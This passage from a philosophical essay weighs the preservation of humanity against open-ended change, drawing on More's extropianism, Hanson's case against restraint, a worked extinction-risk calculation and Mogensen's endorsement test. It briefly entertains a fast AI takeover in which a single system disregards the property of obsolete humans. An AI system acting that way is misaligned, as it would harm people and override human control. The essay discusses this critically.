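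Handfield finds it more plausible that, as Parfit's perfectionists believe, what matters is how high our achievements eventually rise. He says he can't refute this view, but he isn't convinced by it. It gives us no reason to go on once we can't do better, and he expects physical limits and a shortage of resources to stop us from improving eventually. Mathematicians, for example, might never run out of theorems, but they would run out of energy to power their computers and heat their rooms.

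But we might never know that we had passed our peak. A physicist in 1900 could reasonably have thought that most of the important discoveries had been made, only a few years before relativity and quantum mechanics. Handfield accepts that we may only ever grow less confident that there is more to achieve, and he expects the universe to settle the question eventually. Until then, a person who values the highest possible achievement has a reason to keep humanity going.

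### The case against restraint

In *Principles of Extropy*, the philosopher More (2003) makes one of the most enthusiastic cases for open-ended change. He uses "extropy" as a metaphor for everything that helps us flourish, including intelligence, vitality and the drive to improve. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* calls the principles the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism, a movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology.

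More describes present-day humans as a transitional stage between our animal past and a posthuman future. He thinks it is absurd to accept a natural limit on lifespan, and he wants people to question every limit on their intelligence and freedom. He also rejects the idea of a perfect society, because perfection would leave nothing to improve. He writes that "timidity and stagnation" are "ignoble, uninspiring responses" to the power of technology. If people had always treated their natural condition as something to respect, we would still have surgery without anaesthetics.

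More shares some of the humility that critics of human dominance recommend. He thinks we are an early stage in the history of minds, and he expects people to keep correcting their values, including his own principles. But he disagrees that we should restrain our power. He might say that people who really believed they were an early stage would want to move to the next one.

Hanson, the economist who imagined the short-lived "spurs", complains in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that fear has held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and new kinds of financial assets. He admits that with fewer restrictions we might have had a few more accidents, but thinks we would also have flying cars and a better world overall.

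The strongest part of this case concerns losses that nobody notices. Newspapers report it when a new drug kills a hundred people. But if regulators delay a good drug for five years, thousands may die who would have lived, and their families won't know that a treatment was possible. A society that counts only the visible losses will restrict too much and still think it is being careful. Restraint can also become a habit. People who never try anything dangerous may lose the skills they would need against a new disease or an approaching asteroid, and have no time to relearn them.

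Hanson also thinks that people who want our descendants to share our values want something that has never happened. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that values have always changed, and changed faster whenever our abilities grew faster, as when foragers became farmers and farmers became industrial workers. Since change is speeding up and lives aren't getting shorter, each of us sees more of it, and older people have more time to dislike what younger and more powerful people want. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* applies this argument to machines. Hanson thinks the fear of an AI with alien values is very close to a fear of changed descendants in general, and he asks whether it can matter so much that one kind of descendant comes from metal and mathematics and the other from sex and parenting.

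The differences he lists could matter a lot, even though he is right that nobody can expect their great-grandchildren to agree with them. He says that in the most dramatic AI scenario, change happens much faster (implausibly fast, in his view), and a single system would be less likely than a whole world to respect the property of people who had become obsolete. Someone could reasonably accept that each generation replaces the last and still object to a change that gave her no time to adapt and took away her home. Nor does the fact that values have always changed make every change acceptable. Languages have always changed too, but we would object if someone made it impossible for parents to talk to their children.

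### Choosing which limits to accept

More's language overstates his opposition to caution. He says it makes sense to develop powerful technologies carefully, that we should keep what works for as long as it works, and that we should be radical in our aims but cautious in our methods. A supporter of restraint could agree with nearly all of this. The two would still disagree about which limits we need, but both could value curiosity as well as humility.

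Limits can also encourage invention. When countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, chemists developed replacements to use in refrigerators and spray cans. A ban on cruel farms would give people a reason to invent better substitutes for meat. But a ban on telescopes wouldn't produce better astronomy. The effect depends on whether the limit rules out a harmful way of doing something or the whole activity.

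Hanson's bargain of more accidents for more progress is a good one when people survive the accidents and learn from them. Aviation became safer this way, as investigators learned from crashes. But the bargain may be a bad one if an accident could cause human extinction. Suppose humanity develops fifty new technologies, each of which makes the world 1% better if we survive it but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. After fifty successes, the world would be 64% better (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64), but the chance of fifty successes is only 60.5% (0.99⁵⁰). The expected value is therefore slightly lower than if we had developed none of them (1.64 × 0.605 ≈ 0.995).

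If the chance of disaster were 0.1% each time, we would have a 95% chance of surviving all fifty, and the expected value would be 56% higher than if we did nothing. Refusing all fifty technologies would then be a serious mistake, as Hanson says. So the argument about restraint depends largely on how dangerous each technology is, and we can't learn that from a love of novelty. A cautious society would also want to separate the dangerous technologies from the rest, such as flying cars, which may kill their passengers but are unlikely to kill everyone.

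### Losses that cannot be undone

People who value change usually want to be able to try something else if an experiment fails. This is partly why More favours open societies, which let people compare ideas and abandon the bad ones. Nobody could undo human extinction, so the reason to wait before making way for a successor also applies to making room for new forms of life.

Thomas also takes irreversible losses seriously. In an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2017), he says it is "very rational" to fight the loss of a whole species, because we may never get it back and it may have future value we don't yet know about. Evolution has produced wings several times, in insects, birds and bats, but never the same species twice. His argument applies to humans at least as much as to a frog or an orchid.

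A critic could reply that keeping humanity also causes irreversible losses, because some creature that would have evolved in our absence never will. This is true, but every choice prevents countless possible species from existing, including the choice to let humanity die out. We know nothing about most of those species, but we know a good deal about what we would lose with humanity. The reply does give us a reason not to occupy every habitable place, because the more places we leave alone, the fewer possible species we prevent from evolving.

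Leaving our works behind may do little to make extinction less final if nobody ever finds them. Handfield imagines a meteorite that is about to kill everyone. In one version, it also vaporises all our art. In the other, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some time, but one person suffers a brief, intense pain, like a hard kick in the shins. Handfield doubts that the survival of paintings nobody will ever see could make up for even that pain. A library would be worth more if someone might later find it and learn to read it, but then most of its value would depend on the reader.

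### How much change humanity could survive

Humanity will change whatever we do, so anyone who wants to preserve it has to decide how much change is too much. Measuring similarity to people alive today won't be enough, because small changes accumulate. Suppose each generation keeps 99.9% of the traits of the one before. Parents and children would seem much the same, but only 37% of the original traits would remain after a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and less than 1% after five thousand generations. If humanity has to stay similar to us, it will end at some point along the way, although no generation will have reason to think it ended in theirs.

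Mogensen's other suggestion was to ask whether we could endorse the changes that lead from us to our descendants. The answer can differ even when the descendants are exactly the same. Suppose they feel no jealousy. In one history, people spent centuries discussing what jealousy did to their lives, and parents gradually chose to have children without it. In the other, a company secretly altered everyone's drinking water to make its workers easier to manage. We have much more reason to think of the first history as humanity growing up and of the second as something that happened to it.

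It is harder to say whose endorsement should count. If only the people living after a change have to approve of it, a drug that made everyone approve of taking it would pass the test. If the people at the start have to approve of everything that follows, humanity may have ended several times already, since a forager from 20,000 years ago might be appalled by offices, prisons and old people's homes. Hanson thinks competition and new technology have changed our values more than careful reflection has. If he is right, most of the changes that produced us would fail a strict version of the test.

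Under a more modest test, each generation would judge only the changes it makes, with enough time and freedom to reverse those that go badly. The forager's grandchildren might have approved of planting seeds, and their grandchildren of living in villages, even if nobody would have chosen the whole series of changes in advance. This test would allow humanity to change enormously, but would rule out changes that people can't refuse or that happen too quickly to correct.

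People could also change at different speeds. More wants self-transformation to be voluntary, so some people might live for a thousand years with minds we couldn't follow, while others went on having children and growing old much as we do. This could satisfy conservatives, since humanity as we know it would still exist, as well as those who prize novelty, since there would be plenty of it. But the people who stayed the same would soon be much weaker than their neighbours, and their survival would depend on whether those neighbours still valued keeping them.
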